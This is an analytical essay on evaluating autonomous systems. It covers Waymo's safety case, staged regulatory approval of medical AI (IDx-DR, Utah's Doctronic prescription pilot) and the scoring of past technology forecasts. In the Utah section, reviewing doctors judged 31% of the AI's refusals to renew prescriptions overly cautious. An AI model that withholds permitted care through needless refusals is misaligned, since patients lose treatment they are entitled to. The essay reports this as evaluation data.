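A safety case starts with an overall claim, such as "this car poses no unreasonable risk on San Francisco's freeways." This is divided into claims about particular hazards, each with a standard to meet and test results as evidence. For roadworks, the claim might be that the car recognizes a closed lane and stays out of it. The evidence could include simulations, trials on a closed track with cones missing or knocked over, and supervised drives past real closures. The case should also state its assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge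 them. One assumption might be that remote staff will answer within a given time.

A safety case can also cover a danger too rare to measure. For example, to show that its refund agent can't leak the customer list, the retailer could attach the permission settings that deny the agent access and the results of attempts to get around them.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the company usually writes it and may overlook a hazard or overestimate a fix. Waymo's freeway service shows why the argument has to be tested in operation. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after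 construction zone incidents*.

Three Waymo cars then entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states. It said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a count of crashes. Waymo's published comparison is also poor evidence about freeways because it uses human crash rates for surface streets.

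Waymo updated its whole fleet by November 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with their stop signs out. Federal regulators have since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the known incidents happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. A safety case would be more useful if the company specified in advance how many such incidents, over how many encounters with stopped buses, would make it withdraw its safety claim and take its cars off routes with school buses.

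## Staged permission for autonomous systems in medicine

Medical regulators often require a company to commit to its standards of evidence before it sees any results. An AI system that acts without a clinician usually gains permission in steps. The maker states what the system is for and which patients it may test, and agrees with the regulator on how accurate it must be. The maker then tests the system in ordinary clinics without changing it during the trial. If the system passes, the maker may sell it only for the stated use, must report serious harm, and can't freely change it. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine after a trial of this kind.

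### The IDx-DR trial

That system, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend, and IDx-DR lets a family doctor's office do the screening. A staff member photographs both eyes, and no doctor has to interpret the pictures. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the software recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or screening again in 12 months.

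Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. The staff who ran the system had never photographed an eye and got four hours of training. Each patient also had a much more thorough examination, in which certified photographers took wide-angle stereo pictures and a scan of the retina's thickness. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the software's result. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept IDx away from it until the trial ended.

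The trial tested how well the software detects retinopathy that is more than mild, or swelling at the center of the retina. Its *sensitivity*, the share of patients with either condition whom it flags, was 87.2%, against a goal of 85%. Its *specificity*, the share of patients with neither condition whom it clears, was 90.7%, against a goal of 82.5%. The software gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients with a complete expert grading, or 96.1%.

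The formal statistical test was easier than those goals suggest, because IDx-DR only had to show that its true sensitivity was above 75% and its true specificity above 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the system passed comfortably. If a regulator had required the lower bound to reach 85%, the trial would have needed more patients or a better system.

A nearly identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter reference examination, photographs taken by newly trained staff, and less selective recruitment. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33% to 73% of cases by the same grading standard. Those doctors saw different patients, so the comparison is indirect, but a test that misses one case in eight may still find more disease than the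 usual examination.

### What the percentages mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose a group of clinics screens 1,000 people, of whom 200 have the disease. That is close to the 19.4% rate among trial patients not recruited specifically for poorly controlled diabetes. As in the trial, the software gives no result for 39 people, about 30% of whom have the disease.

| Software's answer | Disease | No disease | Total |
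|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 164 | 72 | 236 |
| Screen again in 12 months | 24 | 701 | 725 |
| No result | 12 | 27 | 39 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 236 people the software refers, 164 (69%) have the disease. Of the 725 it tells to return in a year, 24 (3%) have it. Those 24 probably have milder cases, since the software caught all 16 trial patients with the most advanced form.

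The clinics also need a rule for the 39 people without a result. If the clinics refer all 39, 24 people with the disease go home unaware of it, compared with 36 if the clinics send all 39 home. The trial's staff kept this group small by retaking photographs and, when that failed, using drops to widen the pupils. Almost a quarter of patients needed the drops, so a clinic that skipped them would get far fewer results from the same software.

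The percentages also depend on how many of the people tested have the disease. If only 50 of the 1,000 people had it, about a third of the referrals would be correct, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity can also change with the definition of disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one grading system and 68% under another.

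According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians and reports that over 1,000 clinics have deployed the test. The number of clinics is evidence that the test is used, but it doesn't measure how much sight the test has saved.

### When accuracy didn't carry over

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy had matched specialists on stored photographs. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described how nurses used it at 11 Thai clinics. In the first six months, the software rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Many clinics couldn't darken the room, which made good photographs harder to take. The study's rules sent patients with rejected images to a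 specialist, sometimes a long journey away, even when the nurse thought the image was clear enough.

The software also needed an internet connection to send each image away for analysis. When one clinic's connection failed for two hours, the clinic screened about 100 people that day instead of 200. A study of stored photographs couldn't have found these problems, because they wouldn't lower the system's accuracy on the images it graded.

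Google's team changed the rules so that a specialist looked at rejected images before anyone had to travel. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published much better results in 2022 from a larger trial in Thailand's national screening program. Among 7,651 patients, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images. Its specificity was about the same as theirs. The early problems therefore came mostly from the arrangements around the software, which people could fix.

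Hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a US supplier of patient-record software, before outsiders had published a thorough check of it. The model alerted staff to patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but did not act autonomously. Epic had reported a 76% to 83% chance that a patient with sepsis would get a higher score than one without. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found a 63% chance, where random scoring would give 50%.

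At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It sent alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. One likely cause is that the model had learned partly from signs that doctors were already treating an infection, such as orders for antibiotics. A model can score well by using these signs without alerting doctors to infections they haven't already noticed.

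STAT News reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore don't describe the current version. They do show the risk of accepting a developer's accuracy figure before a hospital has tested the system on its own patients with the alerts switched off.

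### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying staged permission on a system that makes treatment decisions. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. The AI checks a national pharmacy database and then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

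Under Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), human review decreases in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals by itself, and a doctor reviews each one afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

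Some news accounts differ on the first threshold. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, for example, gives it as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Whichever figure is correct, a doctor still had to approve every renewal in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

In May, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors called 31% of those decisions overly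 cautious.

So in every 100 requests, the AI proposed about two renewals that neither doctor endorsed and held back about nine that a doctor would have allowed. The 97% agreement rate favors the AI, because Doctronic sent only the disagreements to a second doctor, whose review could raise the rate but never lower it. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, though the state has started an independent review. The doctors also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem that the AI hadn't asked about.

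The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents but didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. Even a perfect first phase would be only modest evidence of safety. If each of the 250 patients made one request and the AI approved 72%, doctors would see 180 proposed renewals. If none were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still plausibly be as high as 1.7%.

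Monthly sampling is also slow to find rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and makes a dangerous mistake in one in 500. Doctors who review 50 to 100 of the renewals have only a 10% to 18% chance of seeing such a mistake in any month.

A bigger weakness is that the agreement names benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores. IDx had to meet scores it had accepted before its trial began, whereas Utah officials have to decide whether 91% is good enough after seeing it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can respond to the system's overly cautious decisions by tuning it to approve more renewals. That may well help patients, but the cases doctors reviewed before the change would be weaker evidence of how the system performs after it.

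### What critics and defenders say

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began. They argued that every refill calls for a clinical reassessment, since patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a related objection that the AI can't measure the blood pressure of a patient requesting a refill of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but that he and other experts want it to meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors.

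The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. This is a good answer to the charge of immediate danger, but it doesn't address what happens when doctors no longer review each renewal beforehand.

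The more interesting defense compares the AI with ordinary care. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office observes that clinicians often renew prescriptions with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. It also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Delaying a renewal can do harm too, so a fair test would compare the AI with what patients get now. But the office concedes that a full medical record matters most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist who talks to the patient has information the AI lacks. Nobody yet knows how many of those deaths easier renewals would prevent.

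The criticism changed the pilot. The office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring extra questions and regular doctor's visits for people on blood thinners. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause denying liability for malpractice from its terms of service. The state has since dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

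HealthDay describes a second Utah pilot, in which an app from Nolla Health has been prescribing acne creams and gels since October 5. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued and for the next 400 patients afterwards, then review at least 10% each month. A smaller first phase is reasonable for drugs whose usual side effects are redness and peeling. Nolla met with the licensing board before the launch, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews.

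### More proof for more risk, and rules for changes

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on what to use, has a general method for matching evidence to risk. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* sorts products into three tiers. Tier A covers software that helps run a health service, such as a staff scheduling program. Tier B covers products that give people health information or let them keep a symptom diary. Tier C covers products that diagnose, treat or guide care. IDx-DR and Doctronic's AI would both belong in tier C.

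The framework has 21 standards, which cover design, value, performance, cost and deployment. NICE applies some of the design standards to every product and exempts tier A from others. It requires studies of effectiveness mainly for tier C. A scheduling program therefore doesn't need a clinical trial, while a system that tells a patient they are healthy needs strong evidence.

NICE can also give a product limited approval while its maker collects evidence. In January 2026, it conditionally endorsed eight digital technologies for asthma and gave their makers three years to produce enough evidence for a full endorsement (McCarty, 2026, *NICE offers conditional endorsement for eight apps for asthma*). A pilot could combine Utah's approach, which reduces human review as evidence accumulates, with a deadline like NICE's, so that a company can't remain in a trial phase indefinitely.

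US regulators have had to adapt their rules to products that keep changing. A company normally needs a new FDA review for each significant change to a device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the company can instead include a plan in its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

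For example, the maker of an eye test might plan to support a second camera. In its plan, it would commit to photographing 500 patients with both cameras and releasing the update only if sensitivity with the new camera stays above 85% (the figures are invented). The plan wouldn't cover an update that also looked for glaucoma, because the maker hadn't described that change and the FDA hadn't reviewed any evidence for it.

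### Which rules suit general-purpose agents

A general-purpose agent can do too many different tasks, from summarizing contracts to changing customers' bank details, for anyone to run a trial of each. But a regulator or buyer can approve a particular deployment, meaning one agent with certain tools for one job. The retailer's refund agent has an operating domain about as narrow as IDx-DR's, even though its underlying model can do many other things. The retailer can therefore run the same kind of trial, staffed by its ordinary clerks instead of the vendor's engineers. It should also report how many requests the agent can't decide and what happens to those customers, as the IDx-DR trial did for unreadable photographs.

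Staged review also suits such an agent, provided each stage is large enough to rule out the errors that matter. By the 3/n rule, a retailer that can tolerate a serious mistake in at most one refund in 1,000 needs about 3,000 refunds with no serious mistakes before it stops approving each one in advance, so a first stage the size of Utah's would be far too small. The retailer should also write down which result would send the agent back to an earlier stage, because that rule matters as much as the one for moving forward.

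Risk tiers are harder to apply to an open-ended assistant, because it can move between tiers within a conversation. It may explain what a blood test measures, which is tier B work, and then tell the patient to stop taking a drug. One remedy is to set the required evidence for each action instead of each product. An agent might need little evidence to read an appointment calendar but a great deal to send a prescription. Its owner can enforce the difference by withholding access to the prescribing system. Limiting access doesn't work for advice, however, since a chatbot needs no special access to tell someone to stop a medicine.

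Plans for future changes fit AI agents least well. A device maker can describe a new camera in advance, but a vendor that replaces an agent's underlying model can't list everything the agent will do differently. The vendor can still commit to requalifying the agent, as the READY method requires after a material change, and keep the old model in service until the new one passes. People could then review the new model's first few hundred decisions before they take effect. This would be much quicker than repeating a trial like IDx-DR's, which took about six months just to enroll its patients. Some AI models now remain current for less time than that.

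## How past technology forecasts were scored

IDx agreed to its passing scores before its trial began, but few technology forecasters specified what would count as being right. People who check old forecasts therefore usually have to choose the passing mark decades later, when they already know what happened. The *resolution rule* is the rule for judging a forecast right or wrong, and the *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it names.

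The main studies of past technology forecasts report accuracy from 14% to 89%, and a large part of that range comes from differences in what scorers count as a correct forecast. Suppose someone predicted in 2016 that AI agents would handle refunds for online shops by 2026. One scorer might mark the forecast right because an agent has handled a refund in a demonstration. Another might require shops to use agents on real requests, and a third might require agents to settle most of the country's refunds.

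### How a scoring study works

A scoring study usually has five steps, each requiring judgment. Most of the examples below come from *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, in which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy tried to find out how far it could trust forecasts of ten years or more.

1. Collect forecasts. A famous forecast is easier to find than a forgotten one, and it may be famous because it came true.
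2. Drop the vague ones. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define reliable. If scorers discard such statements, vagueness costs the forecaster nothing.
3. Fix a resolution rule. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. The date when this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions.
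4. Find evidence. A 1980 forecast gave the number of cities that would pass a million inhabitants by 2000. Even for that fairly precise claim, researchers found figures only for other years and had to do some guesswork.
5. Grade. Someone has to decide what to do about near misses, such as a machine that arrived two years late or does half of what the forecaster described.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

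In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel grade the list. The panel judged about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts correct, but fewer than half in each of the other fields.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts rated each of 100 forecasts on a scale from 1 (a remarkable prediction that has come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that has come true, and a 3 meant "not yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 met that standard. Cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers were among the best rated,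 while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

Averaging the experts' scores can produce odd results. If four experts give a forecast a 1 and four give it a 3, it passes with an average of 2, although half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. If five give it a 2 and three give it a 3, it fails with an average of 2.4, although most of the panel thinks it has happened. The scale combines how impressive a prediction was with whether it came true, so an expert who was impressed can offset one who doubts it came true.

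Albright suggested that the computing forecasts did well because computing capabilities were already rising steadily, and costs falling, in 1967. That is plausible, but nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same 100 innovations, so it is hard to tell how much of the 80% reflects skill rather than easy questions.

Muehlhauser also asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which is ambiguous. But they also listed "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept odds of up to five to one in favor, or a probability of 83%. This suggests that they gave each innovation on the main list a probability above 83%. If about 45% came true, they were badly overconfident, unless the panel judged the forecasts very harshly.

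Some forecasts were right about the engineering but wrong about what people wanted. Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, pointed out that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible but people didn't want them. A forecast of such stores would therefore count as correct only if it were scored on feasibility rather than use.

### When timing decides the grade

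The US defense department paid for a much larger effort, which graded forecasts mainly on their dates. In the first round, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) studied about 300 forecasts and counted one as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would count as a success if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, about 38% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, and 14% of those with longer horizons.

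Fye and colleagues also found that experts' forecasts most often came true eventually, while forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. Experts often know what others in their field are trying to build, but the date also depends on money, customers and regulators.

Carie Mullins of the analysis company Tauri Group extended the study in 2012. According to New Space Economy, her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, considered 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion. But the team couldn't build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate, so knowing a forecast's method and time horizon helps only modestly in judging its accuracy.

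Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of long-range forecasts alone. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% rule to forecasts from 16 documents about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. Mullins's team determined the outcomes of 435 of the 761 assessable forecasts, and 152 of those 435 (35%) had succeeded. The team lacked the time and evidence to settle the rest. The success rate for all 761 could therefore range from 20%, if all the unsettled forecasts failed, to 63%, if they all succeeded. The actual rate is probably far from both extremes, but the unsettled forecasts add much more uncertainty than chance does.

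The team rated how much interpretation each verified forecast had required, and 41% had needed a moderate amount or a lot. For example, a 1964 report predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942, so the team suspected that it had misunderstood the forecast.

This time, accuracy did not fall as the horizon lengthened. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20. One reason may be that the 30% rule allows a wider margin of error, in years, for longer forecasts. A five-year forecast has to come true within a three-year period, while a 30-year forecast has an 18-year period.

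The 30% rule can also fail forecasts that most people would call right. Open Philanthropy describes a 1975 forecast of which antennas would make up the deep-space stations on Earth in 1985. Mullins marked it wrong because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Another forecast, from 1978, was that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the forecast failed because the share had reached 55% in 1985, slightly too early to pass. Some forecasts, such as that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, don't predict the date of an event.

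### 81 military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti reported far better results. They chose five sources from 1990 to 2000 that described the military technology of 2020: a novel, a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book and an Army project. They removed statements that were vague or that concerned naval operations, air operations, or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They then reworded the rest and merged similar ones, which left 81 forecasts.

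A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a finished system that had passed its tests (level 8), had one on sale, or was using one in operations, even experimentally. Ten senior scientists graded the forecasts independently, each skipping subjects outside their expertise, so between four and ten people graded each one. The scale ran from 0 ("not true at all") through 0.5 ("half true") to 1 ("entirely true"), so they could give partial credit when, for instance, a forecaster expected a vehicle to do two jobs and it did one.

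Kott and Perconti assigned each forecast the prevailing mark among its graders rather than the average. They gave extra weight to the graders who knew the field best and to clear published evidence. They summarized the 81 final marks in several ways. The first row of this table is inferred from the totals they report.

| What counts as success | Forecasts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely true | 56 of 81 | 69% |
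| More than half true | 59 of 81 | 73% |
| Average of all marks, with partial credit | n/a | 76% |
| At least half true | 66 of 81 | 81% |
| A promising direction for research | 72 of 81 | 89% |

The first four scores all use the same marks. Seven forecasts were exactly half true. They add 3.5 points to the total used to calculate the average, seven to the count of forecasts at least half true, and none to the count of forecasts more than half true. Each of these choices is honest, but a reader who sees only "81% accurate" would probably not guess that the figure includes forecasts that were half wrong.

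The 89% is the share of forecasts that Kott and Perconti, going through the list themselves, judged to point to a field with significant progress and active research. It doesn't measure whether the forecasts came true. A forecast could meet this standard even if the weapon it predicted always remained twenty years away. Two contradictory forecasts could also both meet it. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, and another predicted that no ground or air platform would have one. At most one of them can be right about 2020, but both concern the same field of research.

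Forecasts about information technology scored highest, as in Albright's study. The average score was 0.87 for forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for those about weapons, protection and vehicles. This difference is better evidence than the overall average because Kott and Perconti applied the same rules to both groups.

### What the 76% leaves out

Kott and Perconti's scoring ignored the many doubts that forecasters had expressed. If a source said that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, Kott and Perconti changed this to a plain statement that it would be available. This scoring is too harsh on some forecasters and too generous to others. Someone who gave ten technologies a 60% chance each, and saw six arrive, judged the odds correctly but would score only 60%. Someone who called a technology barely possible would get full credit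 if it arrived.

Some forecasts were also very safe. One from 1996 was that multispectral sensors, which record several bands of light, would be available in 2020, though a Landsat satellite had carried one since 1972. The scoring rule required a technology to exist by 2020 but set no earliest date, so a forecaster could get full marks for describing something that already existed.

All ten graders were civilian employees of the US Army, and both authors held senior posts at its research laboratory. The graders therefore had the knowledge to recognize a working system, but they may have been generous about technologies the Army was developing. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) warn that experts who assess their own work through critical reviews often draw measurably wrong lessons. This warning applies only partly to the Army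 graders, who were mostly assessing other people's forecasts, but a few graders from outside the military would have been a useful check.

The study appeared in 2018, so the grading took place before 2020. A system that missed the standard in 2018 could have met it by 2020, and a few of the forecasts were for 2025. The early grading therefore probably made the forecasts look somewhat worse than they were.

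The largest omission from these scores is technologies that nobody predicted. If forecasters name ten inventions and eight arrive, they score 80% whether they missed two other important inventions or two hundred. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this, writing that failing to foresee a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one. An army that used the 76% to judge how well it could prepare for 2020 would overlook the inventions most likely to surprise it.

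### Should adoption count?

Kott and Perconti did not score how widely a technology had been adopted or require proof in operation, because armies often wait for a military need before they field new weapons. They also found readiness easier to judge objectively than adoption or impact.

The first argument holds for some of their forecasts. A weapon that disables electronics with a powerful pulse could be ready but stay in storage for decades, so its absence from the battlefield wouldn't show that engineers had failed to build it.

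But other forecasts on the list were about use, for example that mine-resistant vehicles would be "widely used" and that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. If one finished system is enough to make these forecasts true, the rule scores an easier claim than the one the forecaster made. Fielding can also be observed. The United States bought thousands of mine-resistant vehicles for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and anyone can compare that number with the size of its fleet. For a forecast of wide use, the scorer could set a share in advance, as the TechCast forecasting project did by asking when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialized countries.

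The readiness rule also did not prevent disagreement. Six of seven graders gave 0.5 to the forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, and one gave it 0. The V-22 Osprey, a troop transport with tilting rotors, had been in service since 2007, so the graders were presumably unsure whether it counted as a combat aircraft.

Many people want a technology forecast to cover adoption. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting to include the rate at which a technology spreads. Leaving adoption out probably also raises the score. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. Effects and adoption aren't the same, but both depend on what people do with an invention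 once it works.

### One robotic scout under three rules

One of the 81 forecasts was that a robotic ground vehicle would be used as a scout. Seven of the nine graders gave it full marks, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0.3. Its verdict changes with the rule:

- *Demonstrated.* The forecast passes. Engineers had shown long before 2020 that a robot could drive ahead of soldiers and send back pictures.
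- *In operational use.* It passes if small robots count. In 2002, US soldiers in Afghanistan sent tracked robots light enough to carry into caves before entering themselves. Someone who pictured a vehicle the size of a jeep, scouting ahead of a column of tanks, could reasonably disagree.
- *Widely fielded.* It fails if this means that most scout units in a major army have such vehicles as standard equipment. Armies had bought thousands of small robots by 2020, but mainly for bomb disposal, and the US Army was still testing larger robotic combat vehicles in experiments with soldiers.

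The grader who gave the low mark of 0.3 may have had a larger vehicle in mind, because the forecast didn't specify a size.

The forecast of a robotic scout appeared in Ralph Peters's 1991 novel, so its horizon was 29 years, and the 30% timing rule would accept any date from about 2011 to 2028. If the caves in Afghanistan count as the first use, the scout arrived nine years before that range began. Fye and colleagues would then have marked the forecast wrong, though Kott and Perconti could give it full marks for the same event.

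### Comparing 14% with 76%

Kott and Perconti describe their 76% as far higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts, but the two figures measure different things. The horizons also don't overlap much, because Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, while the military forecasts looked ahead 20 to 29 years.

The timing rule alone could produce most of the difference. Suppose that of 100 forecasts made in 1995 for 2020, 76 come true at a steady rate over those 25 years and the other 24 never do. If a forecast counts as correct whenever the event happens by 2020, 76% are correct. Under the 30% rule, the event has to happen between mid-2012 and mid-2027, so only about 23% are correct. This example leaves out any differences in partial credit or in how finished a technology has to be.

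The 14% is also an unreliable estimate of how often long-range forecasts succeed under the 30% rule. When Mullins applied that rule in 2018 to technology forecasts from other documents, all with horizons of ten years or more, 37% succeeded. The choice of documents can therefore change the success rate greatly, even under the same rule.

The 14% is evidence that long-range forecasters often get dates wrong, which matters to someone deciding when to buy a technology. Someone choosing what to research has more use for the 76%, which is evidence that much of what informed people described in the 1990s existed in some form by about 2020. The two figures therefore can't show that military forecasters are five times as accurate as others, or that forecasting becomes easier beyond 20 years. A proper comparison would require finding the date when each of the 81 military technologies first met the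 standard, and then grading both sets of forecasts by both rules.

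## Scoring forecasts about self-driving cars and AI agents

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. His January 2026 scorecard was the eighth update. Fixing the dates in advance removes some of the guesswork involved in the older scoring studies, but Brooks still has to decide whether each event has happened.

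Most of Brooks's entries about cars give a year before which something won't happen. Such predictions are easy to defend because no delay can make them wrong. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share was still under 8.5% in the first nine months of 2025, so the prediction is almost certainly right as worded. Brooks nevertheless writes that he was far too optimistic, judging himself more harshly than his wording requires.

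### A taxi with nobody at the wheel

Brooks graded himself more leniently on taxis. In 2018, he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" before 2032, even in a restricted area. In January 2025, he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but he did not mark his prediction wrong. He objects that remote staff help the cars, and that Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops and rarely drops him at his own house.

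Brooks had been grading forecasts as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. For cases like this one he added a fourth grade, "hemming and hawing". It covers events that seem to have happened early but differ from what people expected, mostly because a company promised a system that needs no human help and then relied on people behind the scenes.

The new grade is more informative than a plain "right" or "wrong", but Brooks added it seven years after making the prediction, and it spares him a large error. His 2018 entry doesn't mention remote staff. He argues that people then understood "self-driving" to mean that nobody would give the car any further instructions, and that level 4 means the same. The SAE levels are less strict, since a level 4 car may still receive remote advice.

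The opposing view is that a car with nobody at the wheel is driverless. Waymo's remote staff advise the software but don't drive the car, just as an airline pilot who follows an air traffic controller's instructions still flies the plane. California's regulators also use the word this way, since they gave driverless permits to companies that employed remote staff. By this definition, Brooks was wrong by about eight years, or by twelve if Waymo's 2020 service in Phoenix counts.

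Brooks has an economic reason for his stricter rule. Driverless taxis were supposed to be cheap because nobody would have to pay a driver, and he expects that how often humans intervene will determine whether the companies make a profit. He points out that Waymo also uses an app called Honk to pay gig workers around $20 a time for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Still, one remote agent for every 43 cars is far fewer people than one driver per car. The fairest grade for the wording Brooks published is probably "too pessimistic", with a note about the remote help.

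Other entries don't depend on whether taxis with remote staff count as driverless. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. In January 2026 he counted five cities with Waymo service. By August there were 15, but Waymo would have to more than triple that number by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong.

### What executives predicted in 2017

Brooks also keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of the predictions were for 2025 or earlier. By his reading, none of those 18 has come true, even late.

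The looser definition of "driverless" would help some forecasts more than others. An executive who predicted that somebody would run a taxi with no one at the wheel by 2021 could cite the taxis in Phoenix, but the definition would not help one who promised that their own company would sell families a car that drives itself anywhere. The chart also collects bold promises, which Brooks uses to show how strong the hype was, so it is weaker evidence of what the industry's engineers believed.

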